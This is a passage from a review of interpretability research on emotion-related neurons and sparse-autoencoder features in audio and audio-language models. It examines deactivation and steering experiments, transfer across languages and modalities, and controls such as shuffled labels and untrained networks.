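The same problem is more serious for the steering gains of 2 to 3 points. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering with the margin rule raised accuracy on the matched emotion by 2.73 points but lowered it on each of the others by an average of 0.60 points, so overall accuracy rose by less than a tenth of a point. Audio Flamingo 3 shows the same pattern. Amplifying the anger neurons seems to make a model output "anger" more often, whether or not it is the right answer.

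Zhao and colleagues also tried steering without knowing the correct label. They amplified the neurons for the model's first answer, for all emotions at once, or for each emotion in proportion to how active its neurons already were. The best of these methods raised accuracy by about one point on average in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, but none consistently helped Kimi-Audio. Amplifying the neurons for all emotions at once sometimes lowered accuracy, which they take as a hint that the sets of neurons compete.

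### What the entropy result implies for M2D

The entropy rule did badly in these models, with gaps of 1.00, 0.10 and −4.61. In Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, deactivating the neurons it selected hardly affected even the matched emotion. This is relevant to M2D because Kawamura and colleagues used a rule from the same family.

The two studies differ, though. M2D is an encoder without gated layers, and its firing rates are the proportion of clips, rather than token positions, on which a neuron fires. Its output goes to a linear classifier, whereas the audio-language models write an answer. Kawamura and colleagues also removed the least active neurons, while Zhao and colleagues mention no such filter for the entropy rule. Without one, the rule can select mostly neurons that almost never fire, which would explain why deactivating them had so little effect.

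An activity filter may not be enough to fix the rule. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* used a version closer to the one for M2D. It removed inactive neurons, kept those with low entropy, and then picked the ones that fired most for each emotion. The task was to turn a neutral recording into an emotional one. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering with the matched emotion's neurons raised the share of successful conversions by 1.82 points, but steering with other emotions' neurons raised it by 2.21. One possible reason is that the last step can select the same neuron for several emotions, as it did in M2D, and steering with heavily overlapping sets of neurons would have similar effects.

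These results show that a low entropy score is poor evidence that a network uses a neuron. M2D's neurons may still be important, since deactivating the 22 shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy for both. Of the several hundred M2D neurons that passed the entropy step for emotion, only those 22 have been tested by deactivation.

The mean-difference rule would suit a repeat of the M2D study better than the margin rule if the aim is to find neurons shared by anger and happiness. The margin rule assigns each neuron to a single emotion, so it could never find shared neurons. For example, a neuron that fires on 40% of the clips for anger, 40% for happiness and 5% for each of the other four emotions has a margin of zero, but the mean-difference rule would score it .23 for both anger and happiness.

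### Transfer between datasets and languages

If a neuron helps a model recognise anger in general, one identified from a television comedy should also help it recognise anger in a podcast. Zhao and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-Omni by choosing neurons with the margin rule on one dataset and deactivating them while testing on another, in all six directions between IEMOCAP, MELD and MSP-Podcast. For emotions labelled in both datasets, accuracy often fell most on the emotion the neurons were chosen for. The size of the effect varied between pairs of datasets and sometimes depended on which of the two was used to choose the neurons.

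Neutral transferred least well. Zhao and colleagues suggest that "neutral" may mean only that evidence for the other emotions is missing, so it need not have its own neurons that transfer. Low accuracy could also contribute, because intervening on neurons can't reduce accuracy much when it is already low. A later study by some of the same researchers tested Qwen2.5-Omni on MSP-Podcast with slightly different answer options, and the model recognised only 24.67% of neutral clips.

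That later study, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026), added a fourth model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, and used speech in 12 languages. The researchers applied the margin rule separately to each of eight languages and kept the other four (French, German, Persian and Russian) for testing.

Most pairs of languages had a Jaccard coefficient below .10 for the same emotion, which the researchers describe as minimal overlap. A coefficient of .10 means that two languages share about 18% of their neurons for that emotion. Two random lists of neurons of the same size would have a coefficient of about .0025, so .10 is still 40 times the level expected by chance.

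Neurons chosen from one language can also transfer well to others when the languages' lists overlap little. In Kimi-Audio, deactivating the neurons chosen from English speech gave an average gap of −12.80 points on the four test languages, close to the −13.00 on the eight selection languages, which include English. The gap was larger for neurons chosen from Urdu (−15.02) and much smaller for those chosen from Polish (−3.47). The lists may contain different members of a larger group of neurons with similar functions.

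To find neurons that work across languages, the researchers standardised each neuron's scores within a language, averaged them over the eight languages, and subtracted a small penalty for variation:

score = mean − 0.3 × standard deviation

The resulting lists gave a gap of −19.31 on the test languages in Kimi-Audio. Larger penalties weakened the effect, which came close to that of random neurons in all four models when the multiplier reached about 3. The advantage therefore comes mainly from averaging over several datasets rather than from requiring the languages to agree.

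The researchers also estimated what share of the variation in firing between emotions was the same in every language. Among the most selective neurons, this share ranged from .30 in Qwen2.5-Omni to .59 in MiniCPM-o. The rest cannot all be attributed to language, because each language was represented by a single dataset with its own speakers and recording conditions. In a follow-up analysis, whether the speech was acted or natural mattered at least as much as how closely the languages were related.

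Text models are a useful contrast because they process no audio. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual text encoder, on English sentences labelled with six emotions, then examined its next-to-last layer on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian text. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded strongly to the same emotion in all four languages, and 35% in only one. The rest were weakly active. A mixture of shared and language-specific neurons can therefore arise from words alone, so finding such a mixture in an audio-language model doesn't show that the shared part comes from the sound of the voice. The comparison is loose, since Singh and colleagues defined neurons differently and deactivated none of them. Their model was also not very accurate, with macro-F1 scores between .346 and .439.

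### Transfer between speech, faces and speech generation

*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* ran a harder test, checking whether neurons chosen from voices also matter for faces. It applied the margin rule to MSP-Podcast speech clips and, separately, to labelled photographs of facial expressions from AffectNet. The models were Gemma 4 12B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni, and the emotions were anger, fear, happiness, neutral and sadness. The study then deactivated the speech neurons while the models judged faces, and the face neurons while they judged speech.

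| Model | Recall, speech | Gap on speech, speech neurons | Gap on speech, face neurons | Gap on faces, face neurons | Gap on faces, speech neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 35.87% | −16.30 | −9.37 | −28.33 | −18.93 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 27.47% | −7.00 | −4.87 | −11.16 | −5.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36.93% | −13.47 | −8.43 | −10.65 | −6.47 |

The swapped neurons produced 45% to 70% of the gap that each sense's own neurons did, which is a good deal of transfer for lists that overlap only slightly. Steering also transferred, as amplifying the face neurons raised accuracy on the matched emotion in speech by 2.4 to 4 points.

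The speech results come from models that recognised emotions poorly. Their recall was 27% to 37%, and guessing among five options would give 20%. A model that recognised the emotion in a fifth of the clips and guessed the rest would be right 36% of the time, and 44% of its correct answers would be guesses. The researchers chose the speech neurons using clips that the models answered correctly, so the models may have guessed on many of those clips.

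MiniCPM-o has the additional problem of answering "neutral" to almost every clip in MSP-Podcast. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues report the same 27.47% average for it on that dataset, with 98.67% of neutral clips correct, 2.67% of sad ones and 1.33% of fearful ones. They collected just 36 correctly recognised fear clips from it in total. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* describes sampling 100 per emotion, which would have been hard for fear if the model behaved similarly in that study. MiniCPM-o's speech neurons for fear and sadness are therefore poor evidence about what the two senses share.

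*Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* selected new neurons for speech generation instead of reusing those from emotion recognition. The researchers asked three models to repeat a neutral recording in an angry, happy, sad or surprised voice. They then chose neurons using only the conversions in which an automatic judge identified the requested emotion and no more than 15% of the words had changed. The method carried over to speech generation, but it is not yet known whether the same neurons are involved in both recognising and producing anger.

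The method worked best in Qwen2.5-Omni. Steering with the neurons that the margin rule selected for the target emotion raised the share of conversions that matched it by 4.27 points according to one automatic judge and 3.60 according to another. Steering with other emotions' neurons had almost no effect. In MiniCPM-o, even the target emotion's neurons had almost no effect. In a blind listening test, 20 people heard 100 pairs of clips from Qwen2.5-Omni and preferred the steered version 62% of the time and the original 27%, with the rest undecided.

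The steered model also changed more of the words. Its word error rate rose from 19.00% to 29.65%, and doubling the steering strength raised it to 203.65%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors. For voices that the researchers had not used to choose the neurons, steering still produced a strong gain for anger but none for happiness.

### Whether the neurons serve the emotion, the word or the choice

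In all the recognition experiments, the models had to choose from a list of emotion words. If deactivating a neuron makes a model misclassify angry clips, that neuron might respond to the angry voice, represent the concept of anger, or help the model choose from the list.

Zhao and colleagues took precautions against some of these possibilities. They shuffled the options for every clip, so a neuron could not produce the effect by favouring a particular position. But the word for anger is always on the list, so a neuron could still produce the effect by favouring that word. Testing on separate clips shows that the effect is not tied to particular recordings, though it may still be tied to particular speakers. The random sets rule out general damage. None of these controls shows whether the neurons help the model recognise anger in a voice or only make it more likely to choose the word "anger".

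*Emotion Across Speech and Faces* acknowledges that neurons in late layers may partly encode the choice of an answer. It argues in response that the models gave only an option letter, and that neurons found using two senses and two datasets overlapped and had matching effects. This is good evidence against the idea that the neurons merely help to write the word "anger". It is weaker evidence against the idea that they represent a decision that the answer is anger, because both senses have to feed into that decision, so a decision neuron would also be expected to transfer between voices and faces.

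Lin and colleagues tackled the question more directly, by comparing a model's response to angry voices with its response to sentences about anger. In the audio condition, they played a clip and then asked about the speaker's emotion. In the text condition, the model read a description such as "The speaker feels angry", with no sound at all. For each label c, they averaged every neuron's activation over the clip or the sentence and subtracted its average for the other labels:

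s(c) = μ(c) − average of μ(c′) over the other labels

The study took the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each condition and looked for neurons that appeared on both lists. It tested Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio on anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness.

| Model | Overlap, same emotion | Overlap, different emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | .174 | .113 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | .121 | .074 |
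| Audio Flamingo 3 | .202 | .115 |

In Qwen2.5-Omni, the lists of 100 neurons for an angry voice and for a sentence about anger share roughly 30 neurons, compared with about 20 when the emotions differ. This difference is statistically significant in all three models, but most of the overlap is not specific to one emotion. Overlap is measured with the Jaccard coefficient, which would be about .0001 for random lists.

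DeSTA2.5-Audio is especially informative because its developers left the language model's weights unchanged and trained only an adapter that feeds sound into it. The language model's neurons must therefore have acquired their roles from text, and any that respond to angry voices do so because the adapter turns those voices into input the language model could already handle. This means that part of the emotion category in this model comes from language.

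The overlap persisted in Qwen2.5-Omni when Lin and colleagues replaced the emotion words with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry" and "joyful" for "happy". The new lists of shared neurons had an overlap of about .52 with the original lists for the same emotion and at most .05 for different emotions. Deactivating the new neurons did almost as much damage as deactivating the original ones, so the neurons follow the word's meaning rather than its spelling.

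Lin and colleagues then deactivated increasing numbers of the shared neurons for all five emotions together, until accuracy fell by more than a tenth of its original value. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition reached that point with 1,618 neurons deactivated, about 0.3% of the total. Recognition of animal sounds, speakers' gender and spoken language didn't reach it until 71,812 were deactivated. All these tasks use multiple-choice questions, so the neurons can't simply be a general mechanism for choosing an option, though they could still be a mechanism for choosing among emotions.

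The order of the prompt gives some evidence on this last possibility. The clip comes before the question, and these models process input from left to right, so activity during the clip can't depend on the answer options. When Lin and colleagues deactivated neurons only at the audio positions, emotion recognition in Qwen2.5-Omni still failed well before the other tasks, but they had to deactivate 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618. So the shared neurons contribute partly while the model processes the voice. The eightfold difference suggests that they also contribute much of their effect later, when the model reads the question and answers it.

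For steering, they used only text. They calculated how a neuron's average activation differed between sentences about the target emotion and sentences about the emotion in the clip, and added a multiple of that difference while the model processed the clip:

new activation = old activation + λ × (μ_text(target) − μ_text(clip))

Steering emotion-sensitive neurons made the target answer significantly more common than steering random neurons did for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and emotion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, random neurons from the same layers as the emotion-sensitive ones did no better than other random neurons, so the difference was not due to which layers the neurons were in. With strong enough steering towards happiness, the model answered "happy" for every silent clip, compared with 20% of clips without steering and at most 45% when random neurons were steered.

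These neurons can produce the answer even when the clip is silent and contains no happy voice. They appear to represent a concept that the model can recognise in a voice or a sentence and uses to answer. This role is narrower than responding to any emotion in speech, but broader than favouring one word.

Zhao and colleagues may have identified different emotion-sensitive neurons, since they used another selection rule and kept about 2,650 per emotion instead of 100. Testing those neurons with Lin and colleagues' sentences would show how many also respond to text. Another useful experiment would be to deactivate the anger neurons, play the model an angry clip, and ask it a question that involves no emotion words, such as whether the speaker's voice is harsh or how a listener might react. If those answers changed too, the neurons would be contributing to how the model processes the voice, but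 if the model only stopped choosing "anger", they would be contributing mainly to the label.

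## How human categories are read into learned features

Researchers found all the neurons described so far by starting from human labels. They sorted clips by emotion words and then looked for neurons whose activity followed the sorting. That order of work invites a general objection:

1. The researcher chooses the categories.
2. The selection rule returns the best-scoring neurons for each category, even if the best are poor.
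3. The researcher names those neurons after the category.
4. Such neurons would therefore turn up whether or not the network divides sounds that way, so finding them is weak evidence that it does.

Keeping a fixed share of the top-scoring neurons selects some for any set of categories, even a meaningless one. Suppose someone sorts clips by the last digit of their file numbers and keeps the top 0.5% of neurons for each digit, the share that Zhao and colleagues kept for each emotion. Firing rates would differ between these groups only by sampling error. If that error follows a normal distribution, the top 0.5% of neurons would still score at least 2.6 standard errors above the average. In Qwen2.5-Omni, that would give about 2,650 neurons for each digit.

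### How well the argument holds

Every measurement starts from a category that somebody chose, so choosing emotion categories in advance is not a fault in itself. Raters who heard CREMA-D's clips without video recognized the intended emotion much better than chance, so the labels correspond to something audible. But the speaker's gender, the sentence and the force of the voice are audible too, and a researcher who tests only emotion words can't find out whether one of these fits the network better.

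Zhao and colleagues' method always returns neurons because it keeps a fixed number per emotion. The rule that Kawamura and colleagues used can return none, and it left their supervised network without neurons for some classes in other datasets. A network can therefore fail to cover every class, but covering them was easy for emotion because only six classes had to share the selected neurons. Both networks covered all six.

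The name "anger neuron" can be read as shorthand for a neuron that passed the rule for clips labelled anger. Read this way, the name is harmless, but we can't infer anything from it about the network's own categories. The same neuron may also be given several names. Kawamura and colleagues found both emotion neurons and gender neurons using CREMA-D's clips, but they do not report how many neurons were in both groups.

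The argument is weakest in its conclusion, because a biased search can still find something real. The test is whether the chosen neurons predict anything about new clips. Neurons matched to file numbers would fail, because sampling error doesn't recur in new clips. When Zhao and colleagues deactivated the neurons they had chosen for an emotion, recognition of that emotion got worse on new clips, so their neurons do have predictive value.

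Predictions of this kind rule out chance as an explanation for the neurons, but they don't establish that the network mainly uses the distinction being tested. Neurons for male and female voices passed a similar test in MelHuBERT, and neurons for forceful speech might pass it too. To show that a network has a category for anger, a researcher needs evidence that the label "anger" predicts the neurons' behaviour on new clips better than rival descriptions do.

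### Where the categories come in

Human categories shape a study through its list of classes, before anyone looks at a neuron. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) re-examined heart measurements from 46 people who had described their emotions in their own words over 14 days. Three participants, presented as examples, used 26, 17 and 9 different labels. The researchers trained a classifier on only the three labels each person used most, so it could not have found a pattern for any of the others.

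Researchers may then remove clips that don't fit the classes. Belaref and colleagues' majority rule for podcast turns, for example, makes the boundaries between emotions look sharper than they are in ordinary speech. Zhao and colleagues also dropped every clip that the model had misclassified, so an angry clip that the model classified as sad was not used in the search for anger neurons.

The rule for selecting neurons can also depend on the classes. Kawamura and colleagues used a looser entropy threshold for everyday sounds than for CREMA-D, so they count about 369 or 737 selective neurons in M2D, depending on the labels used.

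Researchers add names and theories after they have found the features. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, searched the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio for interpretable features, obtained descriptions of them from other AI models, and then grouped the relevant ones under headings they chose themselves, such as Happy, Angry and Female. Kawamura and colleagues used Russell's circumplex to interpret the neurons shared by anger and happiness, but another theory would have fitted at least as well. Some psychologists distinguish approach emotions, which move a person towards something, from withdrawal emotions, which move a person away. They usually count anger and happiness as approach, and fear and disgust as withdrawal. This agrees with M2D's groups even for fear, the emotion that fits the arousal reading worst.

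### Shuffled labels

The simplest control repeats the analysis with the labels shuffled among the clips. Azari and colleagues needed this for their heart data because people used some words much more often than others. If half of a person's reports were "calm", a classifier that always predicted "calm" would be right half of the time. Their classifier averaged 47.1% accuracy. They retrained it 1,000 times on shuffled labels, and the original result fell in the top 5% of the resulting accuracies, so the labels carried some information about the heart.

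For M2D, shuffling would show how low the entropy scores can fall by chance, but it would not change how many neurons pass the entropy step, because that number is fixed in advance. Kawamura and colleagues do not report such a run. The effect of deactivating the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness suggests that at least those neurons are not chance findings.

Shuffling emotion labels across the whole dataset breaks the link between emotion and everything else, including the sound of the voice, so a neuron that responds only to loudness will pass the test easily. Shuffling labels within groups is stricter. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method to test probes that predicted, from a text model's internal states, whether the model would recover the right answer. Success rates differed by position in the text, so a probe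 could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate intact. All 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average AUC of .284 in one model and .263 in the other.

The equivalent for emotion is to shuffle labels among clips by the same actor. This would change the baseline little in CREMA-D, where every actor performed the full set of emotions, but it could matter in conversational recordings, where one speaker may be angry far more often than another. Shuffling only among clips of similar loudness would be a stricter test, because a neuron that still responded more strongly to angry clips than this baseline predicts would be responding to more than loudness.

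### Control tasks and untrained networks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a related check for probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a text model. A probe might score well by memorising which words are usually nouns. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

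selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Representation | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

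The two probes on ELMo's first layer were almost equally accurate, but the small neural network learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones, so its high accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Probes on the untrained layer were also almost as accurate as probes on ELMo's second layer. By accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing to the second layer, and only selectivity clearly separates the two layers.

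In speech, random labels can be assigned to speakers instead of words. For example, a researcher could give each of CREMA-D's 91 actors a random emotion and label all of that actor's clips with it. A probe that learned these labels would be recognising actors, and its accuracy on other clips from the same actors would show how much speaker recognition could contribute to an emotion score. Testing the real emotion probe on actors absent from its training data is a more direct safeguard against mistaking speaker recognition for emotion recognition.

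Selectivity is harder to interpret than the formula suggests. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe. A model that represents speakers in detail would make the actor task easy and lower an emotion probe's selectivity, however well the model represented emotion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so memorising each word's tag is the best possible strategy.

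High selectivity also doesn't prove that a probe reads the intended property. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but that inference is too strong for emotion. A probe that relied on loudness could do well on the real emotion labels and badly on random labels for 91 actors, since loudness alone can't identify that many people. Control tasks detect memorising, but not reliance on a cue that accompanies the emotion in every recording.

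Speech researchers have used untrained networks as a control for longer. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) trained probes to tell the sounds "l" and "r" apart. The probes were 90% to 99% accurate on trained models and 62% to 71% accurate on untrained ones, where guessing would give 50%. A network with random weights preserves much of the information in the sound it receives, and a probe can use that information. According to the survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021), probes on untrained models often score well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer. For one of the models in *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), a probe identified speech sounds from short stretches of activations almost as well when the model had random weights as when it was trained.

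An untrained control would be particularly useful for M2D. Angry clips tend to be louder, and louder clips have higher spectrogram values, so some neurons would probably fire more for anger even with random weights. Kawamura and colleagues started their supervised comparison network from random weights, but they report its neurons only after training. If an untrained M2D also had neurons for all six emotions, we couldn't infer anything about what M2D learned from finding them in the trained model.

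### Rival ways to sort the same clips

The researcher can also keep the network and the clips and change only the categories, for example by sorting CREMA-D's clips by actor, gender or sentence. For one of the dataset's 12 sentences, actors also performed each emotion at low, medium and high intensity. If the neurons found for anger also fired for high-intensity sadness and fear, "intensity" would describe them better than "anger".

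Entropy scores from sorting clips by different labels aren't directly comparable, because the maximum entropy depends on the number of classes. A neuron that fires on 60% of men's clips and 20% of women's has shares of .75 and .25 and an entropy of .56, which is 81% of the maximum for two classes. If the clips were sorted by emotion, the same neuron might be at 99% of the maximum for six classes, and gender would be the better description. Class size also matters. CREMA-D has only about 82 clips per actor, so sampling error alone makes neurons look more selective for actors than for emotions. Each sorting therefore needs its own baseline from shuffled labels.

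*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) addressed a similar problem. A probe may seem to recognise words in a speech model when it only recognises short sequences of speech sounds, so the researchers removed information about these sounds from the representation before probing for words. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed well above the baselines, which suggests that some layers represent words partly independently of the sounds. The removal was incomplete, however, since a probe could still identify individual speech sounds better than chance. Anyone who removed intensity from M2D's representation before looking for anger would likewise have to check whether a probe could still detect intensity.

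### Emotion categories with and without labels

Psychologists have faced this problem when studying people. Azari and colleagues analysed the same measurements with a supervised classifier, which learns from the emotion labels, and an unsupervised method, which looks for clusters without using the labels and also determines how many clusters there are. If the emotion words name natural groups in the data, the clusters should resemble the labelled categories.

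| Data | Categories | Classifier's accuracy | Chance | Clusters found without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans of 16 people imagining scenarios | Fear, happiness, sadness | 46.1% | 33.3% | One for eight people, two for six, three for two |
| Heart measurements from 46 people in daily life | Each person's three commonest words | 47.1% | Set by shuffled labels | Different numbers for different people |
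| Average ratings of 908 film clips on 14 scales | Nine emotion words | 47.0% | 11.1% | Three |

The classifier beat chance every time, but the clusters never matched the labels consistently. In the brain scans and the heart data, each cluster held a mixture of emotions, and the clusters did not follow valence or arousal either. The films are a partial exception, because one cluster seems to group the pleasant ones. The original study had 2,185 clips and offered viewers 34 emotion words. Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with its highest-rated word and kept the nine words that ranked highest on enough clips. The cluster combined the six pleasant words (adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire) and left out the three unpleasant ones (anxiety, disgust and fear).

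Azari and colleagues give two possible explanations and do not choose between them. Emotion categories may be real, but so faint in these measurements that other sources of variation determine the clusters. Or each emotion word may cover varied episodes with no common pattern, and the classifier may succeed by using whatever else the episodes in a particular study share.

In the brain data, participants heard each scenario twice during a scanning session divided into six runs. The classifier was trained on five runs and tested on the sixth. If the two presentations fell in different runs, the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data, and the classifier could have recognised the scenario rather than the emotion. Hewitt and Liang's control task measures this kind of shortcut.

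The evidence that the clustering method was sensitive enough is also weaker than it looks. The researchers made artificial brain data with clear categories and added so much noise that the signal was far weaker than in real studies. They named each cluster after its most common label, and the names were correct 40% of the time, which they compare with a chance level of 33.3%. But choosing names this way raises the score even for meaningless clusters. If the artificial data had 180 trials, like the real data, three random clusters of equal size would average about 38%. The method may still work well at realistic noise levels.

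If the same comparison were made in an audio model, and clips from CREMA-D fell into six clusters that matched the emotions without labels or emotion training, that would be strong evidence for emotion categories in the network. A failure to match would be only weak evidence against them, because the clips probably differ mostly in speaker, gender and sentence, and clustering would group them by those differences first.

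### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders are the hardest case for the argument that human categories are imposed on learned features, because they find features without emotion labels. Researchers use them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many features.

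The autoencoder is a second network, which learns to rebuild the first network's representation x from a small number of active features:

f = TopK(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. TopK keeps the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Each column of W₂ is a fixed direction in the representation, and each entry of f is the amount of that direction to add. For a recording of a woman laughing beside a busy road, the autoencoder might combine one direction for laughter, one for a high voice and one for traffic. The formula doesn't include these labels, and a direction may not have a name.

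In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, using roughly 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder turns a vector of 768 numbers into 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time. The sampling favoured two collections of acted emotional speech, CREMA-D and ESD. The training program was four times as likely to draw a given CREMA-D clip as a given clip from an ordinary audiobook corpus, and six times as likely to draw a given ESD clip. The autoencoders never received the emotion labels, but actors had recorded these clips to fit the labelled categories.

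### How stable and how separate the features are

A feature that appears with only one set of random starting weights may be an accident of training. Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the same HuBERT activations from different starting weights. They counted two features as the same if both were active in more than half of the moments when either was active. The table gives the share of the 6,144 features that had a match.

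| Test sounds | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

The paper's summary states that over 50% of features are stable across starting weights, but for speech this is true only in layers 10 and 12 of those listed. In the early layers, which de Oliveira and colleagues found most useful for predicting arousal, most features have no match across starting weights. At layer 12, only 180 of HuBERT's features matched one of Whisper's, so an emotion feature in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

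The summary's figure of 19% to 27%, the share of features that must be removed to erase a concept, comes from the spoken letter "A" rather than an emotion. Five speakers pronounced English letters, and the researchers removed features from HuBERT's last layer, starting with those that best distinguished "A". Removing 1,152 features, or 19%, almost erased the letter, while recognition of other vowels held up until more than 27% were gone. The result depends on the classifier, since one with standard limits on its weights could no longer recognise "A" after only 160 to 400 features were removed. Yet one or two of the best features were enough to recognise "A", so the rest must hold many copies or fragments of the same information.

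Emotion was spread across more features than simpler attributes such as gender. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers on five emotions from ESD and on five accents. They needed 500 to 3,000 features to capture most of the relevant information for these tasks, compared with 10 to 150 for the simpler ones. This suggests that the sparse autoencoder did not isolate one feature for anger and another for sadness, although in principle it could have.

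### How labels return

Finding which of the 6,144 features relate to emotion requires human labels. Aparin and colleagues ranked features by the Fisher score, which is high when a feature's average differs a lot between labelled classes relative to its spread within them. This ranking will produce "emotion features" for any set of emotion words, and only tests on new clips or interventions can show whether that name is accurate. The researchers did compare the top features with randomly selected ones and found that the top features carried more of the information.

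In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced the emotion categories earlier, in the autoencoder's training data. They studied IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system that copies emotional style from a reference recording. To train the autoencoder, they generated 56,000 utterances by combining 400 texts, 20 voices and seven emotions. The training objective uses no labels, but the data are divided equally among the seven emotions.

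They then compared each emotional utterance with a neutral one that had the same text and voice. A feature's score for an emotion is

score = share of emotional utterances in which it fires − share of neutral utterances in which it fires

The comparison between angry and neutral utterances carefully controls for wording and voice. The top six features for anger all scored the maximum of 1, meaning that each fired in every angry utterance and in no neutral one. Such perfect separation is a little suspicious, because emotion is rarely that clear-cut. If the angry utterances drew on the same few reference recordings, a feature could get a perfect score by responding to a peculiarity of those recordings.

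Du and colleagues found no overlap among the top six features for anger, happiness and sadness, and they take this as support for emotion-specific features. But random lists of six from 4,096 features would rarely overlap either. Comparing each emotion only with neutral speech also can't show that a feature is specific to one emotion, because a feature that fires for both anger and happiness would score well for both. Such a feature could rank sixth for one and seventh for the other, and so appear in only one of the top-six lists.

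Interventions give better evidence. The researchers amplified the six features chosen for an emotion while the system generated neutral speech, and 20 listeners rated how accurately the result expressed that emotion. The average rating was 3.22 out of 5 for the chosen features and 1.82 for six random ones. Shifting the whole representation along the average difference between emotional and neutral speech scored 3.10, so the sparse features did only slightly better than a single direction that needs no autoencoder. An automatic measure of similarity to anger gave similar scores for the chosen features (.912) and the random ones (.892), which is a reason to trust the listeners more.

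Du and colleagues also trained a larger autoencoder with 10,240 features. It reconstructed the representation more accurately, but its emotion-related features were more fragmented, so the researchers continued with the smaller one, which was easier to interpret. That choice is sensible for controlling speech. But because the more accurate autoencoder fitted the emotion words less well, the result suggests that the smaller one overstates how well those words describe the network.

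Some researchers openly rely on human labels. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds labelled tasks to the autoencoder's training to separate features for words from features for how they are spoken. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) linked features from music models to 66 steps of pitch, 20 of loudness and 20 of timbre. They also chose their categories, but a program can measure pitch and loudness from the recording, so a feature wrongly labelled as pitch is much easier to detect than one wrongly labelled as anger.

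### Names from captions

Automatic captions seem to avoid the need for a researcher's list of words. Faisal and colleagues searched about 118,000 clips for the four that best represented each feature. Their measure multiplies a feature's average activation by the proportion of the clip in which it is active, so a single brief spike in activation doesn't count for much. One AI model captioned each of the four clips, and the researchers instructed another to describe the sound-related concept the captions had in common.

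The instruction assumes that such a concept exists. Human language also shaped the selection of features before any model wrote a caption. Faisal and colleagues kept the 5,000 features whose best clips were most alike according to CLAP, the sound-and-text encoder that Radwan also used. If a feature follows a consistent property of the voice that captions rarely mention, this filter might discard it as incoherent.

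A feature's name depends on the clips used to choose it. On a collection of everyday sounds, names based on the clips that best represented each feature matched the reference descriptions with an F1 score of .60, compared with .15 for names based on random clips. F1 combines how many of the names are right with how many of the references they cover. Experts who listened to clips for 50 features rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, but they heard the clips that best represented each feature, which a good name is most likely to fit. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that explanations of text features scored significantly lower on randomly chosen passages than on a mixture that included the strongest examples.

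Faisal and colleagues also tested steering for emotion. Changing the features they had grouped as Happy turned the model's answer from neutral to happy in 75% of cases, compared with 13% when they changed the model's original neurons. The figures for happy to angry were 47% and 4%. These features clearly affect the answer but, as with Zhao and colleagues' neurons, the change could come from the model's choice of words and not from how it processes the voice.

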